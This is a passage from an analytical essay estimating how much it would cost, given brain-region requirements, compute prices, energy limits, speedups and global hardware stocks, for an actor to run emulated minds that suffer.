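Pain has a sensory side, such as its location and intensity, and an unpleasant side, which is what counts as suffering. Experiments can partly separate the two. In 1997 Pierre Rainville and colleagues used hypnotic suggestion to change how unpleasant volunteers found painfully hot water, without much change in how intense they said it was. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each half of the brain, changed with the unpleasantness, while activity in the area that registers touch did not. Surgeons have also treated severe chronic pain by destroying a small part of the cingulate cortex, and some of these patients say they still feel the pain but it bothers them less. In mice, Gregory Corder and colleagues reported in 2019 that silencing a group of neurons in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, reduced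 the animals' attempts to escape a painful stimulus or tend to the affected body part, but left their reflexes intact.

The experiments show that changing one region changes suffering in a brain that is otherwise intact. They don't show that the region would suffer alone, so we can't conclude that simulating only these regions would produce suffering. No single one of these regions seems necessary, either. In 2016 Justin Feinstein and colleagues described a man with extensive damage on both sides of the brain to the anterior cingulate, the amygdala and the insula, another region linked to pain. He still felt pain and found it unpleasant.

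Some evidence suggests that suffering might not need the cortex. Bjorn Merker argued in 2007 that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness, partly because children born with almost no cortex smile, laugh, and cry in ways that fit what is happening to them. Critics reply that this behaviour might be reflexive, and many of these children keep some cortex. If Merker is right, the bottom row of the table applies, and a year of some kind of suffering might cost less than a million dollars. It might be a simpler kind, without dread of the future or memory of the past, so it could count for less.

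Simulating a smaller brain also makes finer detail more affordable. Sandberg and Bostrom note that an emulation could use different levels of detail in different parts. Simulating the brainstem, which has 0.2% of the synapses, would cost about $370 million a year at level 5. The choice of regions changes the cost by a factor of about 500 at most, while the choice between levels 4 and 6 changes it by a factor of ten million.

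An actor could also leave out most of the victim's world. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, or roughly $5,000 to $9,000 a year. This would add substantially to the $17,500 estimate but little to the others. They think convincing surroundings might be necessary only for the long-term mental health of emulated people, which a torturer would have no interest in protecting. They suggest simulating pain by activating pain receptors when a force or temperature is excessive, but an actor could send those signals to the brain without simulating a body.

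### Missing chemistry

Conversely, a simulation of every neuron might still leave out something that suffering depends on. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still mostly omit neuromodulation, and that recordings of neuromodulators in living brains are sparse. Hormones are also a problem, because many come from glands outside the brain.

Chemistry affects how bad pain is. Patients on morphine often say that they still feel pain but mind it less. The brain also makes its own opioids. In 1978 Jon Levine and colleagues gave naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, to dental patients whose pain had eased after a placebo. Their pain increased, apparently because the brain's own opioids had been reducing it.

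Missing chemistry could make an emulation's suffering either weaker or stronger than a person's. If unpleasantness depends on a chemical signal that the model omits, the emulation might detect an injury without finding it unpleasant. If the model omits the opioids that normally dampen pain, the same injury might feel worse.

The compute needed to simulate the brain's chemistry depends on how finely the model has to track it. Level 6 follows about 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments, 10,000 times a second, and so needs 10^25 FLOP/s. But neuromodulators often spread widely and act slowly, so tracking averages might be enough. A model that tracked 100 chemicals in a million blocks of tissue, with 1,000 FLOPs per update and 100 updates a second, would need 10^13 FLOP/s, which would cost about $175 a year. Carlsmith also doubted that slow chemical signals would add much to the brain's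 computation. The coarse model needs a trillion times less compute than Level 6, but no experiment has yet established whether it is good enough.

### Tests in worms, fish and flies

Experiments on small brains could narrow this range. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest simulating the same brain at different resolutions to find how much a model can be simplified before its behaviour changes. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "detail-first" strategy in the roundworm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish, and the fruit fly. Researchers would record an animal's brain activity, map the same brain's wiring and molecules, and build a model with as much detail as possible. They could then remove one kind of detail at a time. If the model still predicted activity that was not used to build it, moved a simulated body correctly, and reacted as the animal did when researchers switched particular neurons on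 or off, that detail would probably be unnecessary.

The computing for such tests is affordable. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons. If each cost as much to simulate as a human neuron, the arithmetic for one minute of a fly's life at level 6 would cost about $540. Data are harder to get. Zanichelli and colleagues say that no method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Wiring and activity data from the same individual are very rare, and the field has no standard test of whether an emulation has succeeded.

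Progress may still come fairly soon. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported that scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains within three to eight years, and of the human brain in a few decades. Results from small animals may not carry over completely to humans, since a fly has nothing like a human cingulate cortex and a worm may not suffer at all. Behaviour also can't show whether a model feels anything. But flies and fish share many ion channels and chemical messengers with people, so the tests could at least show which of these a model has to include.

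A test of pain chemistry would be the most useful for estimating the cost of simulating suffering. Researchers could expose larval zebrafish to harmful heat, with and without a drug that blocks their opioid receptors, and compare the fish's responses with the predictions of two models. One model would use average opioid levels for whole blocks of tissue, and the other would track the concentration in every compartment. If the averages predicted the responses as well as the compartment model did, adding this chemistry to a human emulation might cost a few hundred dollars a year. If only the compartment model worked, a human emulation with this chemistry could cost more than the world economy produces.

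## How far compute prices can fall

Whatever level of detail suffering requires, the cost of simulating it depends on the price of computing, which has fallen for as long as computers have existed. If the decline continues, an emulation that only a large state could afford today might cost very little in fifty years. For ordinary computers, the price can't fall below the cost of the energy required by the Landauer limit, the minimum needed to erase a bit of information.

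### The measured trend

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated the performance per dollar of AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It divided the chips' total speed by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. It measured speed in bit-operations per second, which is operations per second times the number of bits in each number, so one 16-bit operation counts the same as two 8-bit ones. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which means it doubled about every 1.7 years.

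Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 49% figure is therefore based on twelve quarters and one change of chip generation, which is weak evidence for a forecast of several decades.

An older Epoch AI study, from 2022, covers a longer period. It found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, and its researchers thought the data ruled out a doubling time under two years. The newer figure is under two years, but the two studies measured different things. The older one weighted all models equally, including gaming cards, and used 32-bit arithmetic. The newer one gives more weight to the chips that buyers spent most on and counts low-precision performance in full.

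Both studies use peak speeds and count only the chip's purchase price, not the server or electricity. The newer one also prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100, but an outside buyer would probably pay more.

### Memory gets cheaper more slowly

Faster arithmetic does little to speed up an emulation limited by memory. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied 102 Nvidia chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025. The speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while memory per chip doubled every 3.29 years and the speed of reading it every 3.41 years.

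Those figures are for a single chip, and chip launch prices also doubled about every five years. The table shows growth per dollar, with doubling times calculated from the growth rates.

| What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
| Memory size | 9.0% | 8.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth (reading speed) | 7.8% | 9.2 years |

Del Sozzo and colleagues could not find launch prices for about a third of the chips, so the per-dollar rates are less certain than the others.

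The central estimate for a year of detailed emulation is $350 million, a cost determined by memory. If that cost fell in line with Epoch AI's 49% trend, it would be $6.5 million after a decade. If it fell only as fast as memory size per dollar has improved, it would still be $148 million. To reach $17,500, the cost would have to halve about 14 times, which would take 24 years at the faster rate and 115 years at the slower one.

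The slower rate may be too pessimistic, because it divides a chip's memory by the price of the whole chip. Nvidia's customers mostly want arithmetic for AI, so that price includes a lot of processing power that a memory-bound emulation would leave idle. A machine with more memory and fewer processors might get cheaper faster than Nvidia's chips have.

### Prices rose in 2026

Epoch AI's newer series stops at the end of 2025, and many prices have risen since. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reports that Silicon Data, a firm that tracks chip rents, put an H100-hour at just under $2 in January 2026 and nearly $3 by August. The $17,500 estimate uses a price of $2, which was about right at the start of the year but is now too low.

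The size of the increase depends on the measure. In mid-October, an index of transaction prices stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). In late November, another index, which EconoTimes doesn't name, reached $2.95 (*B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its list price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October (Asianet Newsable, *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, 2026).

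| H100-hour | Measure | Cost per subjective year at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Round figure, close to January 2026 | $17,500 |
| $2.74 | Transactions, mid-October | $24,000 |
| $2.95 | Unnamed index, late November | $25,800 |
| $3.53 | Median advertised price, mid-October | $30,900 |
| $4.50 | Nebius list price from October | $39,400 |

At $2.95 an hour, the $350 million estimate rises to about $517 million.

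Renting a newer chip might avoid the increase. The B300, from the Blackwell generation, cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. That was up from $4.55 a year earlier, but down from $7.72 a month earlier, after new American export rules left Asian data centers with capacity they had planned to rent to Chinese firms. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison, the B300 performs about 3.5 times as many bit-operations per second as an H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed. That is about $2.03 per H100-equivalent hour, or $17,800 a year, provided the mind can run on the very low-precision numbers at which the B300 is fastest. But the late-November index that put the H100 at $2.95 put the B300 at $10.85, which would eliminate the saving.

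Prices have risen partly because of demand for AI computing and partly because of a shortage of memory chips. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, citing the research firm Counterpoint, reports that DRAM, the standard kind of working memory, averaged $1.90 per gigabit (about $15 per gigabyte) in the third quarter of 2026, up from 20 to 30 cents per gigabit earlier. It also reports that DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year, while the quantity shipped grew only about 4% in the quarter. The fast memory on data-center chips is heading toward $4 per gigabit. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

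DRAM prices look unlikely to fall soon. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. According to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), TrendForce expects price rises to slow during 2027, to between 0% and 5% a quarter by the second half, but doesn't forecast a fall.

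Even at these prices, memory chips are a small part of the cost of renting hardware for an emulation. The central estimate assumes about 2 petabytes, or 16 million gigabits. That much ordinary DRAM would cost about $30 million to buy at $1.90 per gigabit, and the fast kind about $64 million at $4. An actor would pay this once, while renting enough H100s to hold the same data costs over $400 million every year. This suggests that a purpose-built machine could be much cheaper, though its owner would also have to pay for processors, the links between them, and the engineers to design it.

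Prices have swung like this before. DRAM peaked at about $1 per gigabit in 2018 and later fell well below that. But forecasters have trouble with the timing. In October 2025 Cast AI, which helps customers manage cloud costs, predicted a sharp decline in GPU prices, according to Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*. The company could point to an H100 rental that was 88% cheaper in September 2025 than in January 2024. H100 rents then rose by about half in the following year.

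The increase from $2 to $2.95 matters to anyone who wants to run an emulation now, but it matters little over several decades. It cancels a little over half a doubling, or about one year of progress at Epoch AI's rate.

### What the electricity would cost

Even if hardware were free, an actor would still have to pay for power, and physics limits how little power a computation can use. The three estimates below assume a mind that needs 10^15 FLOP/s and electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour (kWh).

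An H100, which runs such a mind in real time, draws up to 700 watts.

700 W × 8,760 hours = 6,132 kWh

6,132 kWh × $0.10 = $613

A year of electricity therefore costs about $600 before cooling and power conversion. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* says data centers typically draw 1.2 to 1.5 times the power that reaches the computers, which would bring the total to between $740 and $920.

Electricity is only about 4% of the $17,500 rental price, but it's a larger share of an owner's cost. Epoch AI prices an H100 at $26,000 in 2025, or about $4,300 a year over a six-year life. With electricity, the owner pays about $4,900 for a subjective year, not counting the server and building.

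Hardware as frugal as the 20-watt brain would use

20 W × 8,760 hours = 175 kWh

175 kWh × $0.10 = $17.50

The brain runs on 20 watts, but it can't run other programs, so a programmable computer may need more power to do the same work. If that work takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, compared with about 1.4 × 10^12 for an H100. Blackwell chips have a claimed peak of about 4 × 10^13 operations per joule, but that peak is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that many of them are zeros. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses only 10^12 for real workloads.

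The Landauer limit is much lower. Erasing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin,

energy per bit = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10^-21 joules

A calendar year has 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the mind needs 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 = 3.15 × 10^22 operations. If each operation erases 100 bits,

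bits erased = 3.15 × 10^22 × 100 = 3.15 × 10^24

energy = 3.15 × 10^24 × 2.87 × 10^-21 = about 9,000 joules

A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so the year takes 0.0025 kWh, about the energy in half a gram of sugar, and costs $0.00025.

The figure of 100 bits erased per operation is an assumption. Present designs erase considerably more, because an ordinary circuit for multiplying two 16-bit numbers has over a thousand logic gates, most of which discard information. At 1,000 bits per operation, the year would cost $0.0025.

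The table shows how many doublings of price-performance separate $17,500 from each figure.

| What the actor still pays for | Cost per subjective year | Doublings from $17,500 | Years at 1.7 per doubling | Years at 2.46 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for one H100 | $613 | 4.8 | 8 | 12 |
| Electricity for hardware as frugal as the brain | $17.50 | 10 | 17 | 25 |
| Electricity at the Landauer limit | $0.00025 | 26 | 44 | 64 |

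The last row comes from dividing $17,500 by $0.00025, which gives 70 million, or about 26 doublings. At 1.7 years per doubling, the price would reach the Landauer limit around 2070.

The Landauer limit does little to keep faithful emulation of people from becoming cheap, either. At that limit, the analyst's central case of 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s would cost about 30 cents a year, compared with $12 million for electricity alone on 20,000 H100s. Level 5 in Sandberg and Bostrom's list, at 10^22 FLOP/s, would cost $2,500 a year, and level 6 would cost $2.5 million. Only the finest levels would be unaffordable. Tracking every molecule takes 10^43 FLOP/s, and even at the Landauer limit, emulating one person this way would use almost 1% of the Sun's total output.

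### Whether the trend can last that long

A run of 26 doublings has a precedent. The 2022 study cites an AI Impacts estimate that the price-performance of ordinary processors has risen tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, which makes about 34 doublings in eighty years. Engineers achieved this by replacing vacuum tubes with transistors and then putting billions of transistors on a chip. People in 1940 could not have said how the later gains would come, so someone who expects prices to keep falling can reasonably say that not knowing the next technology is normal.

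But early computers were much further from the physical limits than today's are, so they had more room to improve. Some recent gains also can't be repeated. Nvidia claims a thousandfold increase in AI performance between 2016 and 2024, but that figure comes from comparing 16-bit arithmetic on the older chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the newer one. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter. Carlsmith guessed that a synapse needs about 8 bits, so an emulation might not benefit even from the step to 4 bits.

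Tensor cores were another gain of this kind. Together with 16-bit support, they made 16-bit arithmetic roughly ten times faster, but a brain simulation can't make much use of them. A study by Baily and colleagues that counted only general-purpose cores may be a better guide for such a simulation. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, it found that the price of computing fell by about 24% a year. At that rate, computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, and 26 doublings would take about 66 years.

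Most of the doublings also have to come from energy efficiency. Even if hardware were free, the price would fall only to $613, which accounts for fewer than 5 of the 26 doublings. The other 21 require chips that do more computation per joule. Across the fastest Nvidia chips of each year, 16-bit arithmetic per watt has grown by about 55% a year. At that rate, 21 doublings would take about 33 years. But *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* lists Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip at fewer 4-bit operations per joule than the Blackwell chip before it, because power consumption roughly doubled. Rubin's claimed advantage comes from faster memory and better links between chips, which would help an emulation but don't bring the chip's arithmetic closer to the Landauer limit.

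Ordinary circuits would probably stop improving before they reached the Landauer limit. They represent a bit by an electrical charge and throw away its energy when the bit changes. The charge has to stand out from random thermal motion, which flips a bit of signal energy E with a probability of roughly e^(-E/kT). Keeping errors to one in 10^20 takes about 46 *kT*, or 66 times the limit. The year of simulated life would then cost about 1.7 cents. An emulation might tolerate more errors, since real neurons are noisy, but wires and leaking current would add to the energy.

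Hardware would also have to become almost free. A machine that runs one mind for ten years would have to cost less than a quarter of a cent to keep hardware costs below $0.00025 a year. No law of physics rules that out, but someone would still have to make the machine, house it, and replace it when it breaks.

These objections make the last row of the table doubtful. They are much weaker against the projection for the next seventeen years, in which the same trend would take the price from $17,500 to about $17.50. Proponents of the cheap-suffering argument can stop relying on the Landauer limit and still expect the cost of a simple emulation to fall a thousandfold, as long as hardware and energy efficiency both keep improving through another ten doublings.

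### Going below the limit

Once irreversible chips at room temperature reach the Landauer limit, improving them can't lower the price of compute any further. An actor could still reduce the total cost by using less computation, paying less for energy, computing at a lower temperature, or not erasing bits.

The cost is proportional to both the compute a mind needs and the price of electricity. A mind that needs 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, would cost a hundredth as much. The cheapest solar power contracts so far have been a little over one cent per kWh, and electricity at that rate would cut the price by nearly a factor of ten.

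Running a computer colder saves energy only where the surroundings are already cold, such as deep space, which is at about 2.7 kelvin. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin takes a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300. But on Earth the computer would need a refrigerator, and pumping heat from 3 kelvin up to 300 takes at least 99 joules of work for every joule removed. Even with an ideal refrigerator, the total equals the room-temperature limit. A computer in deep space would need a large radiator, because cold objects give off heat very slowly. For one mind at 3 kelvin, the radiator would have to cover about two square metres.

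Reversible computing could in principle go much further, because the Landauer limit doesn't apply to a computer that never erases anything. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done this way. The machine keeps a record of every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs the computation backward, which returns the record to blanks without erasing it.

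Supporters of reversible computing have some experimental evidence. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues measured the heat from erasing one bit, stored as the position of a tiny glass bead in a laser trap, and found that it approached the Landauer limit when they erased the bit slowly. Engineers have also built circuits that recover part of their charge, and these lose less energy per operation the more slowly they run. If ordinary chips stop improving well above the Landauer limit, reversible chips may be the only way to make further progress, which supporters see as the main reason to develop them.

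The case against avoiding erasure is mostly about hardware. The same 10^15 FLOP/s mind, with one byte for each of 170 trillion synapses, discards 10^17 bits every second. Instead of erasing them, the computer could store them for one simulated second, copy the brain's final state, and run that second backward. It would then have to erase only the old copy of the brain's state, about 1.4 × 10^15 bits, or 1/74 as many. But the stored bits would take up 12.5 petabytes. At late-2026 prices that memory would cost $190 million, and it would save less than a fortieth of a cent per year. Bennett later found schedules that need much less memory, but they repeat more of the arithmetic.

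The backward run also makes the victims harder to count, because the computer passes through every moment of that second again in reverse, and nobody knows whether a mind run in reverse feels anything.

Nobody has built a reversible processor that competes with ordinary ones. Such a processor would also lose energy when it erased bits to correct errors and when idle transistors leaked current. Even for a torturer with no deadline, running slowly saves money only once electricity costs more than the chips, because it uses the hardware for longer. If the owner of an H100 could run it reversibly at half speed and halve the electricity cost per subjective year, from $613 to about $306, the hardware cost would rise from $4,300 to about $8,700 and the total from $4,900 to $9,000.

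## What running a mind faster changes

Running an emulation faster makes its suffering happen sooner in calendar time. Whether the suffering also costs less to produce depends on which part of the hardware reaches its limit first.

Roache's example of the convict who serves a thousand years in under nine hours shows the difference. Suppose he needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run in real time, which is one H100 at its rated speed. A speedup of one million then takes a million H100s, and the sentence costs

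1,000,000 chips × 8.76 hours × $2 = $17.5 million

Running him in real time on a single chip for a thousand years would also cost $17.5 million, and so would running him 1,000 times faster on 1,000 chips for one year. When arithmetic is the limit, speed doesn't change the price of a subjective year.

The million chips could also run a million people in real time for those 8.76 hours. The total would still be a thousand subjective years, but each person would suffer for only about one working day. The cost formula gives the same result for both cases, though many people would think it worse for one person to suffer for a thousand years. Running a mind faster also leaves less time to intervene. By the time a rescuer arrived the next morning, the convict would already have suffered for the full thousand years.

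The economist Robin Hanson reaches the same result in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy of brain emulations, which he calls ems. An em's owner can speed it up by dividing its brain among more processors, so that each has fewer neurons to update, or slow it down by having it take turns with other ems on the same processors. Hanson therefore expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed over a very wide range, so a subjective minute costs about the same throughout that range. He guesses that the range extends to around a million times human speed and that a typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a person. The proportionality fails for very slow ems, because storing an em costs the same however rarely it runs.

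### Using chips that would otherwise sit idle

A memory-bound emulation is the exception, because its owner already pays for more arithmetic than a real-time mind can use. In the central case of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, 20,000 H100s hold one person's synapses and cost $350 million a year. If the same chips run that person five times faster, they produce five subjective years for the same money:

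20,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 ÷ 5 = $70 million

The saving lasts only until the chips' arithmetic capacity is fully used, and the analysis has two figures for how much arithmetic the mind needs. The estimate of a fivefold speedup is based on the neurons alone, which take 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The central total of 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s also includes synapses, learning and the inefficiency of handling scattered spikes. The table shows what each figure implies.

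| Speedup | Chips, counting neurons only | Cost per subjective year | Chips, counting all arithmetic | Cost per subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | $350 million | 20,000 | $350 million |
| 2 | 20,000 | $175 million | 20,000 | $175 million |
| 5 | 20,000 | $70 million | 46,000 | $160 million |
| 10 | 23,000 | $40 million | 92,000 | $160 million |
| 100 | 230,000 | $40 million | 920,000 | $160 million |

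By the fuller count, 20,000 chips could run the person at only a little over twice real-time speed. Going faster requires more chips, and the price stops falling.

Moving data may impose a tighter limit. Under the appendix's assumptions about data traffic, each chip in the pruned central case must move about 310 gigabytes a second to run in real time and can move 300 to 900. The emulation could then run at one to three times real-time speed. The price would be between $120 million and the original $350 million, so the $70 million figure is optimistic.

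The simplest emulation benefits more from running faster. The 2,125 H100s that could run 37 copies of one person could instead run that person up to 37 times faster, also for about $1 million per subjective year. Scattered memory access would reduce this saving too. But copies that learn each need their own stored synapses, while one person running faster needs only one set, so speeding up a memory-bound emulation uses its idle arithmetic capacity better than copying it does.

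### How fast a mind can run

The ceiling comes from the way the simulation advances. It calculates the neurons' next state every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and each step depends on the one before, so the computer can't work on several steps at once. At a speedup of N, it has 100/N microseconds of real time for each step. The neurons' share of that time, on 20,000 chips, is

3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s ÷ 10,000 steps per second = 3.0 × 10^13 FLOPs per step

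3.0 × 10^13 ÷ 20,000 chips = 1.5 × 10^9 FLOPs per chip

1.5 × 10^9 ÷ 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s = about 11 microseconds

At a speedup of 5, each step must finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for synapses and for passing spikes between chips. At a speedup of 10, the limit is 10 microseconds, less than the neurons alone need. Adding chips would shorten the arithmetic, but at a speedup of 100 each step must finish within one microsecond. The analyst points out that a message and its reply take about that long on the network between chips, so no number of chips would make that speed possible.

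This limit on communication is probably too strict, because it assumes that all chips must exchange results after every step. A spike takes perhaps ten milliseconds, or a hundred steps, to travel along nerve fibres from one side of the brain to the other, so chips that simulate distant regions could send their spikes in batches. NEST, a widely used brain simulator, already exchanges spikes only as often as the shortest delay in the simulated network requires. If that delay were one millisecond and the network linking the chips had a delay of one microsecond, the emulation could in principle reach a speedup of about 1,000. Counting neurons only, it would then need 2.3 million H100s. A subjective year would still cost about $40 million, but the actor would pay $40 billion per calendar year.

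Even Hanson's figure of a million times human speed doesn't break any law of physics, but it does limit the size of the machine. The ten-millisecond delay between the two sides of the brain would shrink to ten nanoseconds. Light travels about two metres through optical fibre in that time, so the hardware would have to fit into a small room, while 20,000 H100s fill a large hall.

### Chips built to run fast

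Some neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, already run far faster than brains. BrainScaleS, built at Heidelberg University, uses the voltage of a small physical circuit to represent the voltage of each neuron. The circuit follows similar equations to a nerve cell's membrane but charges and discharges much faster, so the chip doesn't need to calculate the voltage step by step. The first version ran 10,000 times faster than biology and had up to about 200,000 neurons and 44 million synapses on a silicon wafer. The second runs 1,000 times faster than biology and has 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses per chip. Holding the brain's 170 trillion synapses would take 1.3 billion of these chips, and a signal that takes a millisecond in the brain would have to pass between them in a microsecond.

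Larger networks have smaller speedups. In 2023 researchers in Germany used a cluster of reprogrammable chips to run a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex 20 times faster than real time. The model had 300 million synapses and about 77,000 neurons, roughly a millionth of the number in a human brain. Intel says that Hala Point, which has about 1.3% as many neurons as a human brain, can run all of them 20 times faster than real time, and smaller networks up to 200 times faster. If that claim holds for realistic networks, a speedup of 20 may be possible within a factor of 100 of the human brain's neuron count.

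These machines all use simpler neurons than the detailed scenario, and BrainScaleS would be hard to adapt because its equations are built into its circuits. The machines show that small networks can run at high speeds, but not that running faster makes a subjective year cheaper.

### How much suffering the world's chips could run

Speed also can't get around the limit set by the total amount of hardware. If arithmetic is the bottleneck, the time needed to produce a given number of subjective years is

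calendar years = subjective years × FLOP/s per real-time mind ÷ total FLOP/s available

The speedup doesn't appear in this formula, because a mind that runs twice as fast uses twice as many of the chips. As a test quantity, take a trillion subjective years, about as many as the eight billion people now alive would live through in 125 years. With one mind on each of the 40 million H100-equivalents in the analyst's forecast for the end of 2026, that would take

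10^12 ÷ (4 × 10^7) = 25,000 years

The forecast now looks somewhat low. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, compared with 18 million in the forecast. The stock tripled during 2025, so chip makers must have sold about 13 million that year. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued through 2026, the year's sales would be about 33 million and the total about 53 million. Multiplying the 20 million by the 2.6-fold increase that Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives almost the same total, 52 million. At 53 million, a trillion subjective years would take about 19,000 calendar years.

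These counts are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures a chip by its peak speed on 8-bit numbers and includes chips that owners have received but not yet switched on. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million chips were running at the end of 2025. The dataset also doesn't account for retired chips, and most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

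Peak speed may also understate how quickly useful capacity is growing. Li's title refers to an index of how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once, which depends on memory and connections as well as arithmetic. An emulation depends on these too, but the index models a language model working through a long stored text, and its rise came largely from one change of chip generation. A Russian news report on the estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), says that Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200 by this measure, while Epoch AI expects the VR200 to add only a further factor of about 2.2. In a test on a real model, a GB300 reached only about half its calculated capacity.

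No single actor controls all the world's computing hardware, so the table shows how long different amounts of it would take to produce a trillion subjective years, at 10^15 FLOP/s per mind.

| Hardware | Size | Calendar time for a trillion subjective years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data centers, end of 2025 | 1.7 million H100-equivalents | 590,000 years |
| Google's chips, end of 2025 | 5 million H100-equivalents | 200,000 years |
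| World forecast used by the analyst, end of 2026 | 40 million H100-equivalents | 25,000 years |
| World, extrapolated from Epoch AI's figures, end of 2026 | 53 million H100-equivalents | 19,000 years |
| World in 2050, Shiller's example | 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s | 50 years |

Google owns about a quarter of all AI computing power, more than any other company. A government could in principle seize more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Even with all the chips in the United States, running a trillion subjective years would take about 26,000 calendar years.

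The last row uses an example from Shiller, who supposes that the world has 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s of compute in 2050. That would be enough to run 20 billion minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each. An actor would still need all of it for 50 years, or a tenth of it for 500 years.

Detailed emulations need far more time. Shiller also calculates how many minds could run on 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s if each needed 10^18, which is close to the analyst's central figure for a detailed emulation. The text says 2,000, but the correct result is 20,000. Even if all 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s went to such minds, only 20 million could run at once, and they would take 50,000 years to accumulate a trillion subjective years.

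The world's stock of compute could grow much faster than the roughly 28% a year from today's level that Shiller's example implies. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Even if it grew 2.6-fold a year, it would pass 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s in a little over six years, and by about 2037 the world's compute could run a trillion subjective years in one calendar year.

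Growth like that would soon become unaffordable. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centers will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy, and that chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying the stock by 2.6 each year would therefore require spending to double annually, and after seven doublings it would exceed the output of the entire world economy. Constant spending would increase the stock by about 30% a year, so Shiller's example is a reasonable guess if spending levels off. If AI dramatically speeds up economic growth, the example could be far too low.

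### Whether a fast year counts as a full year

The cost formula counts a subjective year in full even if it passes in a minute of clock time, which would take a speedup of about 526,000. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky defend this way of counting in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They imagine an uploaded person running a thousand times faster than a brain, who sees a dropped coffee mug fall slowly to the floor while finishing the newspaper and sending a few emails. One second on the clock is about 17 minutes to the upload. Their principle of subjective rate of time holds that where an experience's duration matters in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts".

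The principle is attractive for emulations because the program passes through the same states in the same order at any speed. A victim makes the same complaints and forms the same memories in a fast run as in a slow one, and would say in either case that a simulated year felt like a year. Counting clock time instead would oddly treat a one-minute burn as nearly 17 hours of pain if the computer ran a thousand times slower than real time, even though the victim would remember only a minute.

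Mogensen questions the principle in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2023). He argues that we know of no account of subjective duration on which it plausibly determines how good or bad an experience is, and that some plausible accounts suggest it doesn't matter in itself. He grants that the principle seems intuitive, since we assess how well a life goes from the point of view of the person living it.

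It is hard to find an account of subjective duration that plausibly measures how much someone suffers. If subjective duration is how long an experience seems to last, someone who overestimates the length of a frightening fall suffers more for every extra second they imagine. If it is the number of separate moments a mind can register, a second of pain might be several times worse for some flies than for a person, because they can see a light flicker several times faster than we can. Few people would accept either conclusion without further argument.

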